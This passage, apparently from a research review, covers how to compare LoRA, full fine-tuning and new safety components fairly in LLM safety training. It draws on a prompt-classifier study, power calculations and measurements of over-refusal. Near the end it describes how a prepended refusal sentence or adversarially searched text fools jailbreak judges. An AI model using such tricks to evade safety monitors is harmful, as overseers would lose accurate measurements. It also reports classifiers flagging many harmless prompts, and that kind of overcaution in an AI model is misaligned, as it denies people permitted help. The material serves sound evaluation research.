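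On a clinical note-taking task with 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, Baseten (2025) found that adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning, while rank 4 began to fall behind.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity, because each attempt gives the model only one score. Thinking Machines estimates about 1 bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits for 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. In its experiments, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

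When trained on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines suspects that training a product of two matrices is harder than training one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so a team can usually avoid the problem by using them.

The best learning rate also rises with the batch size. For plain LoRA on Gemma, it was 0.0002 with 16 examples per update and 0.0011 with 128, and the best scores at the two sizes were nearly the same. In experiments by He and colleagues, plain LoRA's GSM8K score fell from 72.71% to 65.28% at a batch size of 256, but they kept the learning rate at 0.00005, so a higher rate might have recovered some of the loss. It probably wouldn't have recovered all of it, because Lee and colleagues found that scores fell at batch sizes of 256 and above even when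 they tuned the rate.

### What carries over to safety training

None of these studies measured ASR or over-refusal. The effects of α, rank and the starting values come from how LoRA computes its update, so they should apply whatever the training examples teach. We therefore can't assume that a shared learning rate is fair in safety training either. But we can only infer that well-tuned methods would finish as close together on safety as they did on mathematics.

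The learning rate is harder to tune for safety training because no single score shows which rate is best. Too high a rate in mathematics lowers accuracy, which the team will notice, but in safety training it may make the model refuse almost everything, which lowers the attack success rate (ASR). A search for the lowest ASR could then choose a badly damaged model, so the team also needs to measure over-refusal and general ability at every rate.

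Safety datasets are also often much smaller. Lee et al. repeated their mathematics comparison on Gemma with as few as 5,000 examples, or about 78 updates, and the tuned methods still performed similarly. This is the closest evidence for how the methods would compare on a small safety dataset. He et al. found that without retuning, the gaps between methods were wider when there were fewer updates, so a shared learning rate may be especially misleading in a run as short as the one in *Safin-1*.

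The instruction-following test is closer to safety training in content, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the learning rate. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 52,000 instructions with plain LoRA and DoRA. At learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.00063, all the scores were between 26.4% and 28.2%, and both methods collapsed at 0.002. This kind of task may be less sensitive to the learning rate, or the training may have barely changed the skill that the test measures. The paper gives no score for the model before fine-tuning for comparison.

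The LoRA variants' similar scores after tuning also don't show that a new safety component would lose its advantage. All nine variants produce updates that can be merged into the same weight matrices, so their similar scores aren't surprising. A safety component can do something that no change to those weights can. ASIDE is one example, and it kept its advantage when every arm had the same tuning search.

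## A prompt-safety classifier trained under crossed conditions

The re-tuning studies measured mathematics and programming. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, an October 2026 preprint by Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, applied the same discipline to a safety task. They trained small models to label a user's prompt safe or unsafe before a chatbot answers it. All six authors list an affiliation with Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems.

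The models have 400 million parameters and only classify prompts, so the study doesn't measure attack success rate. Its main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe prompts labelled safe and the share of unsafe prompts labelled unsafe. A model that gives every prompt the same label scores 50%. The study measures how much a score changes when only the architecture, the training method or the training target differs, but it doesn't test a new safety component.

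### A matched encoder and decoder

An encoder processes each token using the tokens before and after it, while a decoder, the design behind chat models, uses only the earlier ones. Either can classify text, and researchers have often compared them using models that also differ in many other ways.

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned encoders to recognise harmful answers and compared them with released safety classifiers and prompted chat models. Their 400-million-parameter encoder scored 0.449 on F1, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, while Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter decoder, scored 0.385. But the encoder was trained on the majority vote of seven judges, including Llama Guard 4, and the two models differed in size, pretraining and fine-tuning data. Any of these could explain the gap.

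Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built the Ettin models in *Seq vs Seq* to remove this problem. Each Ettin pair has an encoder and a decoder of the same shape, trained on the same text (up to 2 trillion tokens) with nearly the same recipe. They differ in which tokens can attend to which, and in the training task that goes with that. The encoder learns to fill in hidden words, and the decoder learns to predict the next one. A shared recipe could still have favored one of them, so Weller and colleagues compared each with other open models of its size, and both did well.

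Alderete and colleagues used the 400M pair. The one remaining difference between their two classifiers is that the encoder's classification layer takes the average over all tokens as input, while the decoder's takes only the last token. The "architecture" effect below includes the effect of this difference.

### The design

In a crossed design, researchers combine every option of one factor with every option of the others. Here the factors were architecture, LoRA or full fine-tuning, and the form of the answer. The models answered in one of three ways:

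- A classification head, a small new network on top of the model, produces a score for each label.
- The model writes the word "safe" or "unsafe".
- The model writes that word and then a one-sentence reason.

The encoder can't write sentences, so it has only the head. That leaves two encoder conditions and six decoder conditions. Crossing lets the same runs answer several questions, including whether one factor changes the effect of another. For example, the effect of the reason on LoRA's deficit is

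(full − LoRA, without a reason) − (full − LoRA, with a reason)

A study that trained only with reasons, or only without, could not compute this.

Every condition trained for one pass of 1,818 updates on the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a dataset with human safety labels. The rank-16 adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices and had 8,114,176 parameters, about 2% of the 396 million trained in full fine-tuning. The encoder stores three of its attention matrices as one, so its adapter would have been about 11% smaller than the decoder's at the same rank. The team therefore split that matrix first, without changing what the model computes.

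Alderete and colleagues also found that 219 of the 1,964 test prompts appeared in the training data, 34 of them with a different label. They removed these prompts and those with redacted text, leaving 1,709. After the runs, they discovered that the decoder's LoRA condition had trained only the last layer of its classification head, so they reran it with the whole head trained. Without the rerun, the partly trained head would have made LoRA look weaker than it is.

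The team wrote its analysis plans before the runs and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that later edits could be detected. It labelled the analyses it added afterwards.

### How much one run can vary

The team trained most conditions with 15 seeds. The two conditions with reasons have nine seeds, because one of their ten broke a length limit set in advance.

On the encoder, full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a gap of 2.06 points. The 15 fully fine-tuned models all scored between 83.90% and 85.17%, but the LoRA models ranged from 77.71% to 84.59%. Full fine-tuning led by 7.46 points with seed 43, while LoRA led by 0.02 with seed 55, so a team that ran one seed per method could have reported either a tie or a large advantage for full fine-tuning from the same set-up.

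Runs with equal scores can still give different answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fully fine-tuned one encoder with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The standard deviation of the score between seeds ranged from 0.07 to 18.22 points across tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions it was only 0.24 points, yet two runs still disagreed on about 5% of the answers.

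In the safety study, over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model flagged, varied far more between seeds than accuracy did, with a standard deviation of 9 to 20 points. *Safin-1* based its claim of less over-refusal than LoRA on gaps of 4.6 and 8.0 points from single runs. Large chat models may vary less than 400M-parameter classifiers, but the over-refusal figures suggest a stronger need for repeated runs on chat models than the accuracy scores alone do.

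### Testing whether two methods are equal

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The test only measures whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero, and with few runs they rarely would be. If the team had used three seeds per method and got the same averages and spread on the encoder, the 95% interval for the gap would have run from about −1.2 to 5.3 points. The difference would not have been significant, because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a five-point advantage for full fine-tuning.

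Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which starts by choosing a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. Two tests then try to reject a true difference as low as −Δ and one as high as +Δ:

t₁ = (d + Δ)/SE

t₂ = (d − Δ)/SE

Here d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, which measures how much d would vary if the team repeated the experiment. With 15 runs per method and a 5% error rate for each test, the team can declare equivalence only if t₁ is above 1.70 and t₂ is below −1.70. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval around d to lie inside the margin.

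The team set Δ at 2 points before any run. For the encoder, d is 2.06 and SE is about 0.52, so t₁ is 7.8 but t₂ is only 0.1, and the second test fails. The gap is significantly different from zero, but it could be larger or smaller than 2 points. The same runs would count as equivalent at a margin of 3 points and as different at a margin of 1 point, so the team could have chosen the conclusion if it had set the margin after seeing the result.

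It set the margin at 2 points because one run's score on 1,709 prompts has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Medical researchers sometimes have a better basis for a margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes one of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the change at which patients with back pain report feeling slightly better. For a safety classifier, losing 2 points of balanced accuracy could mean missing four more of every 100 unsafe prompts while doing equally well on safe ones, and a developer might not consider that equivalent.

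### The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning

Scores and gaps below are averages over seeds, as percentages and percentage points.

| Condition | LoRA | Full | Gap | 90% interval | Result at ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | 82.6 | 84.6 | +2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, head | 78.0 | 80.8 | +2.75 | 1.87 to 3.64 | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, verdict | 78.7 | 81.3 | +2.65 | 1.59 to 3.70 | Inconclusive |
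| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7 | 82.6 | −0.08 | −1.25 to 1.08 | Equivalent |
| Encoder, head, both rates searched | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | Equivalent |

The first four rows use preset learning rates, with LoRA's ten times as high as full fine-tuning's. For the last row, the team tried six rates for each method on separate validation prompts, then trained 15 new models per method at its best rate. LoRA gained 1.88 points over its preset result, and full fine-tuning lost 0.56. The two methods would still tie without that loss, since tuned LoRA is also within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning's preset result.

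The best rate in both searches was a quarter of the preset rate, but only LoRA had performed much worse at the preset rate. Part of the reason may be that its adapter used α/√r as the multiplier instead of α/r, which made the multiplier 16 instead of 4.

The team did not search the decoder's rates in the same way, but it retrained the verdict-only LoRA condition at half the preset rate, and the score rose by 1.67 points. This would shrink the 2.65-point gap with full fine-tuning at its preset rate to about one point, so much of the decoder's gap may also come from tuning.

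### The effect of architecture as training data grows

The team scored each model at four points during training. The table compares the gaps, in points, after each number of training prompts.

| Comparison | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 29,095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder over decoder, full fine-tuning | 7.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Encoder over decoder, LoRA | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Full fine-tuning over LoRA, encoder | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
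| Full fine-tuning over LoRA, decoder with head | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Adding a reason, decoder with LoRA | 2.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Adding a reason, decoder with full fine-tuning | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Architecture mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning at every point. The encoder's lead was largest early on, at around seven points after 4,000 prompts. Some of that lead probably came from faster learning, since 4,000 prompts is only 250 updates and the pilots suggested that the models needed about 750 to settle. A team comparing the two architectures on a small safety dataset could mistake faster learning for a lasting advantage.

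Like the LoRA gap, the encoder's lead may be due to untuned learning rates. Both architectures were trained at the same preset rates, and nobody searched for the decoder's best one. By the end, changing the decoder's training target helped as much under LoRA as changing its architecture. When trained to write a reason, the decoder reached 82.7%, the same as the untuned LoRA encoder.

### Why writing a reason helped

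Ministral 3 8B Instruct, an open model, wrote a reason for each training prompt, given the human label. The classifier learned to write its verdict first and then the reason. The reason therefore can't affect the verdict at test time and can improve it only through training.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, found that placing the reasoning after the answer in training data works well. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on commonsense questions when trained on answers alone, 67.2% with the reasoning before the answer and 70.9% with it after. Shuffling the words of the later reasoning lowered the score only to 69.6%, which suggests that the model learned more from which words appeared than from the argument they made.

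Asking for a written verdict instead of using a classification head made little difference under either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Asking for a reason as well added 4.00 points under LoRA and 1.27 under full fine-tuning, and LoRA's deficit disappeared. Alderete and colleagues had predicted that a longer answer would be harder for LoRA and would widen the deficit.

The 2.73-point difference between the two gains is less certain than the gain under LoRA. It remained statistically significant under one of the two corrections for 13 comparisons, but not under the stricter one. Part of the LoRA gain also depends on a weak baseline. The gain falls to 2.33 points when measured against the verdict-only model trained at half the rate, though the model with reasons might improve at that rate too.

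The team then replaced the reasons in LoRA's training data to find out what the model was learning from. One replacement was a fixed sentence that matched the average reason in length (34 tokens) but contained no information about the prompt. The others were real reasons paired with the wrong prompts.

| What follows the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
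|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2 | 58.1 |
| A reason from any other prompt | 80.3 | 44.3 |
| A reason from another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 29.1 |

The fixed sentence added nothing, so a longer answer alone doesn't explain the gain. But the fixed sentence is a weaker control than its length suggests, because the model memorised it within a few hundred updates and then had almost nothing left to learn from it. The misplaced reasons stayed unpredictable to the end of training, and training on them kept 42% to 60% of the gain.

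Oddly, even a reason for an unrelated prompt helps. Reasons with any label add 1.7 points, almost exactly what the verdict-only model gained from halving its learning rate. Unrelated reasons may help because their unpredictable sentences take up part of each update and leave less of it for the verdict, much as a lower rate would. Running these replacements at a tuned learning rate would test this. The remaining gain, which comes from the prompt's own reason, is harder to explain this way.

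This effect is large enough that it could distort a test of a new safety component. If a team trains its component to produce explanations or other extra output, but trains the LoRA control on labels alone, the extra output could add several points that look like an architectural gain.

### Performance on other kinds of prompts

All these scores come from Aegis test prompts, which resemble the training data. The team also tested the models on OR-Bench, ToxicChat and WildJailbreak, and compared them with Ministral 3 8B given a classification prompt but no additional training. OR-Bench consists mainly of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and ToxicChat consists of real user messages. Scores on WildJailbreak and ToxicChat are balanced accuracy.

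| Model | Aegis | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | Toxic OR-Bench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
| Encoder, full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Decoder with head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder with head, full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Decoder with verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
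| Decoder with verdict, full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder with reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Decoder with reason, full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
| Prompted 8B | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

Every trained model beat the 8B model on Aegis but lost to it on WildJailbreak by 8 to 23 points. On OR-Bench, the trained models flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts, while the 8B model flagged 2% to 3%, depending on how it gave its answer. The 8B model also caught more of the toxic prompts than any trained model, so its low rate on harmless prompts didn't come from flagging very little overall.

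A stricter threshold would not fix the trained models, because they often gave harmless prompts higher danger scores than harmful ones, and moving the threshold doesn't change that order. The team set each head model's threshold so that it caught as many harmful prompts as the 8B model did. The best of them, the fully fine-tuned encoder, flagged 30% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts at that setting.

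The 8B model is about 20 times as large, and its pretraining data may have included some of these prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting is better than training. The trained models had also learned how Aegis's annotators distinguished safe from unsafe, which gave them an advantage on Aegis that didn't carry over. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a similar drop for a simple classifier that reads Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations. On a scale where 1 means that every malicious prompt ranks above every harmless one, it scored 0.997 on test prompts from the same sources as its training data and 0.912 when the researchers held out entire sources.

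The finding that tuned LoRA matches full fine-tuning covers only Aegis. At the preset rates, the encoder's gap was two points on Aegis and almost six on WildJailbreak, and the effect of tuning on the larger gap is unknown. When the team put every Aegis prompt in capitals, full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder rose to 6.25 points, but on the decoder with a head its 2.75-point lead became a 2.88-point deficit.

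Adding a reason helped more on these sets than on Aegis, so testing on Aegis alone would have missed most of the benefit. Under LoRA, adding a reason raised the decoder's WildJailbreak score by 13 points and cut the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged from 66% to 29%.

### One task, one corpus and one size

The study covers one task, and labelling a prompt is easier than answering it. Unlike a chat model, a classifier has no other abilities to protect, so the agreement between tuned LoRA and full fine-tuning doesn't show whether LoRA preserves such abilities better. All the training data came from Aegis, including a file that repeats thousands of unsafe prompts. The file raised the unsafe share of the training data to 59%, which may have made the models flag too many prompts.

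By the storage estimate that Thinking Machines uses, a rank-16 adapter of this size could hold about 16 million bits, while the labels and reasons together contain roughly a million tokens. Rank probably wasn't the limiting factor, but the team didn't test this by training at other ranks.

The missing learning-rate search on the decoder is more serious, because the results on architecture and on reasons both depend on decoder runs at preset rates. Adding the search would also be fairly cheap. The whole project, including about a hundred main training runs and all the follow-ups, took 109 hours on rented consumer graphics cards and cost $88.60. Ettin pairs are available from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, so the experiment could be repeated at other sizes.

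## How to design a matched-budget comparison

The prompt-classifier study could hold almost everything equal because its arms trained the same small models on the same prompts. A new safety component usually needs parameters, labels or computation that a LoRA control doesn't use, so a team has to choose which differences to remove. The comparisons in the earlier sections made this choice in very different ways:

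| Comparison | Held equal | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|
| *Safin-1*: Safety State and LoRA | Checkpoint, data, batch size, updates, learning rate | Number and placement of trained parameters; how well the shared rate suited each arm |
| *CLEAR*: gated adapter and LoRA | Prompts, adapter rank and placement, learning rate, batch size | Total parameters, training time, labels, answers imitated, work per prompt in use |
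| Circuit breakers and probes | Data, approximate over-refusal | Trained parameters (about 100 to 1), attack effort |
| Focus and rank-4 LoRA on GPT-2 | Text, trained parameters | Amount learned, part of the model trained |
| S0 Tuning and rank-64 LoRA | Trained parameters, learning rate, steps | Part of the model trained; how well the shared rate suited each arm |
| LoReFT and LoRA in AxBench | Examples, layers | Part of each layer trained |
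| ASIDE and the standard model | Parameters, data, tuning search | Only how the model receives each token's role, the factor under test |
| Alderete and colleagues: LoRA and full fine-tuning on the encoder | Data, updates, seeds, learning-rate search | Trained parameters, compute |

ASIDE allowed the cleanest comparison because its rotation has no trainable parameters. Most components do have them, and no single control can match such a component in every respect.

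### Which budget to match

Training data should nearly always match, but arms with the same examples can still learn from different amounts of text. In the classifier study, the decoder learned to predict 2 tokens per prompt when the target was a verdict, and 37 on average when it included a reason. In *CLEAR*, only the LoRA arm learned to imitate the answers to harmless prompts. A team should therefore count both the examples each arm trains on and the tokens it learns to predict.

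Matching parameter counts is useful for testing whether a component achieves more with a given number of parameters, or when the larger arm might have won through size alone. On Llama-3-8B, *CLEAR* trained 5.51 million parameters and its LoRA control 3.41 million, because the gate adds about 2.1 million. A rank-13 adapter on the same matrices would have nearly matched the larger arm, with 5.54 million.

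Training compute is the right budget for a claim about cost, or when the control might have caught up with more training. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of full fine-tuning's compute per step. For each token and each N × N weight matrix W, full fine-tuning performs three operations:

- It computes the output y = Wx, which takes N² multiplications and additions.
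- It passes the training signal back from y to x, which takes another N².
- It works out how W should change, which takes another N².

LoRA skips the last operation for W because W is frozen. Its two small matrices contain NR numbers each, where R is the rank, and need all three operations, so together they add 6NR. The ratio of LoRA's compute to full fine-tuning's is

(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

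For a weight matrix of size N × N with N = 4096, LoRA uses an estimated 67.1% of the compute of full fine-tuning per token at rank 8, and 79.2% at rank 256. It would lose this advantage at rank N/6, or about 683. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which can take a lot of compute on long texts.

*CLEAR*'s training times on Llama-3-8B roughly agree with the estimate. LoRA took 3 hours 18 minutes and full fine-tuning took 5 hours 8 minutes, a ratio of 64%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the LoRA run used batches of 16 examples and the full run used batches of 4. LoRA trained about 2,350 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but it used only 2.7 times less memory and ran only 1.6 times as fast. Raschka explains that LoRA still has to load and run the whole frozen model, and that gradients have to pass back through the network to reach adapters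 in the early layers.

Two arms with equal parameter counts can need different amounts of compute. Training an adapter that covers all the layers takes about 2N² operations per N × N matrix. The average falls to about 1.25N² if an adapter of the same size sits only in the last quarter of the layers, because backpropagation can stop before the earlier layers.

Matching one budget in *CLEAR* would also leave another unmatched. Its gated adapter took 5 hours 9 minutes to train on Llama, 56% longer than LoRA. Raising LoRA to rank 13 would match the parameter count but add less than half a percent to its compute. Matching the training time would require about one and a half passes over the data for LoRA, so the two arms would train on unequal amounts of data. Clock time is also an imperfect measure of compute. *CLEAR* ran an extra pass for its gate, but it also processed only 4 examples at a time,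 so some of the extra time may come from that setting.

Any claim that one method beats another requires giving each method a fair share of tuning runs. If a team can do only a few runs, it should use them to tune the learning rate. When Lee and colleagues trained Gemma with PiSSA at a fixed learning rate of 0.00002 and varied only the batch size, the best score was 16.1. Varying the learning rate instead raised the best score to about 20.6 at each of three fixed batch sizes.

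A component with more settings is harder to tune fairly. Trying six values for each of three settings in every combination takes 216 runs, whereas trying six values for LoRA's learning rate alone takes six. Lee and colleagues avoided this by choosing architectural variants with at most one extra setting. A team that can't could try the same number of random combinations in each arm and report the best validation score so far after each run, since the ranking may depend on how many runs each arm gets.

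Extra labels count as a budget if they cost money or carry information that the LoRA control lacks. Researchers can remove that information gap by training the control on the same labels through an added classifier, as with *CLEAR*.

Inference compute matters most to a developer who has to deploy the model. A merged LoRA adapter adds none. *CLEAR* first runs the prompt through the model with its adapter off to compute a gate score, then runs the model with the adapter at the strength set by that score. The adapter can't be merged into the weights because its strength changes with every prompt. A developer who can accept the extra pass could instead put a separate prompt classifier in front of a LoRA model, so that combination is the natural control for a claim about deployment.

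### An experiment for an invented module

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory adds a searchable memory to a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The memory contains a trainable safety module with 21 million parameters, which can't attach to the original model. The team claims both that the module makes the model safer than ordinary training would and that the new backbone makes safety training more effective.

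To test both claims, the team combines each backbone with each type of safety training. Each letter stands for the attack success rate (ASR) in one condition.

| | No safety training | LoRA | Module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old backbone | A | B | Not possible |
| New backbone | C | D | E |

The new backbone needed further pretraining to learn to use its memory, so the old one gets the same further pretraining, as in *Safin-1*. Otherwise A − C would include the effect of the extra text.

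The difference D − E measures the gain from using the module instead of LoRA on the same backbone. B − E compares the whole new system with an ordinary model plus an adapter, which is what a developer choosing between them would want to know. For the claim about the backbone, the team needs the interaction:

I = (C − D) − (A − B)

The first bracket is how much LoRA training lowers ASR on the new backbone, and the second is how much the same training lowers it on the old one. If I is positive, the training lowered ASR more on the new backbone. The team should calculate the same quantity for over-refusal, because the larger drop might come only from the new backbone learning to refuse more of everything.

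*Safin-1* reports every condition in this grid except B, LoRA on the old backbone, so readers can't calculate the interaction. At 4B, the old backbone started with an ASR of 7.25%, and LoRA lowered ASR on the new backbone by 1.32 points. The interaction would be positive only if LoRA lowered ASR by less than that on the old backbone, leaving it above 5.93%. At 35B-A3B, the threshold is 4.04%.

The interaction also depends on how the team measures improvement. Suppose LoRA lowers ASR from 40% to 10% on the old backbone and from 20% to 2% on the new one. The old backbone gains more in percentage points (30 against 18), so the interaction I is −12. But LoRA divides ASR by four on the old backbone and by ten on the new one. The ratio may be fairer here because a backbone that starts at 20% can't fall by 30 points, but the team has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

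#### The extra arms

After training, the team retests the new model with its module disabled. If everything else was frozen, this should reproduce condition C exactly, and any difference would point to a mistake in the set-up. Another arm has the module attached but untrained.

LoRA covers all the linear layers. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, rank 8 gives about 21 million parameters, as many as the module has. The team also trains ranks 2 and 32, a quarter and four times that size, on the new backbone. If the rank-32 model is clearly safer than the rank-8 model, the matched control was too small, and the module has to outperform the larger adapter. Keeping α fixed across ranks should keep the best learning rate nearly the same.

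#### Tuning and final runs

Before training, the team divides its prompts into training, tuning and test sets. Rewrites of the same harmful request have to go in the same set, or the test would partly measure memorization.

The old backbone with LoRA, the new backbone with LoRA, and the module each get six learning rates, about a factor of three apart, with two seeds per rate. The team discards any rate that raises over-refusal above 5% on the tuning set or lowers general ability by more than a point, then picks the remaining rate with the lowest attack success rate. If the best rate is at the end of a range, the team has to extend the search in that direction. LoRA at ranks 2 and 32 needs only three rates each, near the best one for rank 8, with one seed per rate.

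Choosing LoRA's learning rate on the test set would inflate its measured gain. Alderete and colleagues first searched for the rate that way and found gains of 1.04 to 1.34 points. They estimated that picking the best of several noisy test scores could by itself produce a gain of 1.03 points, so they repeated the search on validation prompts.

The team then trains every arm at its chosen rate with the same five new seeds, so matching runs use the examples in the same order. Running each seed's arms on the same machine prevents differences between machines from favouring one method. Including the searches and the other ranks, the experiment takes 67 training runs.

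### Comparing safety at equal over-refusal

A single setting for each method can rank them wrongly. After training, the team can make either method stronger or weaker, by multiplying the LoRA adapter by a constant or by scaling the module's output. Each strength gives a pair of scores, and together the pairs form a curve. In this invented example, the table shows ASR at four levels of over-refusal:

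| Over-refusal | 3% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with LoRA | 13% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| ASR with the module | 18% | 13% | 9% | 6% |

Suppose that at full strength the module refuses 12% of harmless requests and LoRA refuses 5%. A paper that tested only full strength would report an attack success rate of 6% for the module and 9% for LoRA, so the module would seem safer. But at equal over-refusal, LoRA has the lower attack success rate at every level in the table, so the module's apparent advantage came entirely from refusing more requests.

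*CLEAR* has a similar problem on Gemma, where its ASR was one point lower than LoRA's but its over-refusal was 5.2 points higher. Without scores for LoRA at greater strengths, we cannot know which method would have the lower ASR at equal over-refusal.

If the curves cross, each method is better over part of the range, so the team should compare them at an over-refusal rate it chose beforehand. It should set each method's strength on the tuning prompts, then measure attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal on the test prompts. The over-refusal rates won't match perfectly there, so the paper needs to report them alongside ASR.

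The set of harmless prompts must be large enough to show that the rates are close. With the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a rate of 5% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Alderete and colleagues judged XSTest too small to separate models a few points apart and used 15,000 prompts from OR-Bench instead. Even 1,500 prompts would reduce the margin to 1.1 points.

### How many prompts and how many seeds

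Suppose the module has an ASR of 10% and LoRA has 14%, and the team tested each on 200 different prompts. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200) = 0.032

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6.4 points. The module's true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from −2.4 to 10.4 points, so this test doesn't show which method is safer.

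To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, the team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.04²

or about 1,030 prompts per arm. That is twice as many as the 510 behaviours in HarmBench.

Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces this number a lot. Some requests break almost any model and others break almost none, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. With 200 shared prompts, the module would fail on 20 and LoRA on 28. If 15 of these prompts break both models, 5 break only the module and 13 break only LoRA. The standard error is then

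√(5 + 13 − (13 − 5)²/200) / 200 = 0.021

The margin falls to 4.1 points, and about 430 prompts would give 80% power. The size of the reduction depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts, which the team can estimate from its tuning set.

Both calculations assume the prompts are independent. Twenty harmful requests, each rewritten in ten ways, make 200 prompts, but the rewrites of one request tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

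More prompts can't correct for an unlucky training run. If the ASR of a method varies between seeds with a standard deviation σ, and each arm has k seeds, the smallest difference the team has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × σ × √(2/k)

If the standard deviation between training seeds is 3 points, five seeds per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.3 points, even with unlimited prompts. This assumes a two-sided 5% significance level and a normal approximation. Detecting a 4-point difference would take nine seeds per arm. Testing five models on the same 200 prompts doesn't give 1,000 independent results, because the runs share both the prompts and the training method.

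A comparison with one seed per arm is especially weak. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which such comparisons showed a false improvement about one time in ten and failed to detect three out of four real ones.

Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many prompts and seeds per arm as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because an interaction combines four attack success rates instead of two. In the classifier study, writing a reason helped LoRA by 2.73 points more than it helped full fine-tuning. That is barely above the 2.54 points the study could reliably detect, even with 9 to 15 seeds per condition.

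### When the judge favours one arm

Automated judges make mistakes, and those mistakes can change the ranking. If a judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, a model with a true ASR of p will have a measured ASR of

s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a LoRA model with a true ASR of 10% will have a measured ASR of 13.5%. Suppose the module's true ASR is 14%, but the judge catches only 60% of its harmful answers because they often begin with a refusal. Its measured ASR will be 12.7%, so the less safe model will appear safer.

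Judges can misjudge a harmful answer because of how it is framed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges against human labels on 596 answers. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful answer changed the verdicts of general chat models used as judges in 39% to 88% of cases, and other harmless-sounding framing changed them in 57% to 100%. A classifier trained for judging changed its verdict in at most 6.7% of cases, but a search using the classifier's own weights found text that fooled it on 21 of 30 harmful answers. A team that trains its module against one judge should therefore test it with another.

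False alarms from the judge can also distort a comparison. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-checked answers and found that standard judges substantially overestimated attack success. The problem was worse for attacks that make many attempts and count any success, because each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, an attack that makes 50 independent attempts would appear to succeed on 39% of requests, even against a perfectly safe model.

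Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and when they disagree, it may not be clear which one to believe. In a collection of 563,216 question-answer pairs, Jeon and colleagues found that their judges' agreement was 0.232 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends that papers report a judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers it catches), and correct ASR for precision. In the example above, multiplying ASR by precision alone gives 9.0% for LoRA and 8.4% for the module, so the module still wrongly looks safer. The team also has to divide by recall, estimated separately for each arm, to recover the true rates of 10% and 14%.

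To estimate recall, people have to label some of the answers that the judge passed as safe. In the module's arm, about 6% of those would be harmful, so a sample of 200 would contain only about 13 harmful answers. The corrected ASR will therefore be rather uncertain, but even a rough check could reveal a problem as large as this one. The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote each answer.

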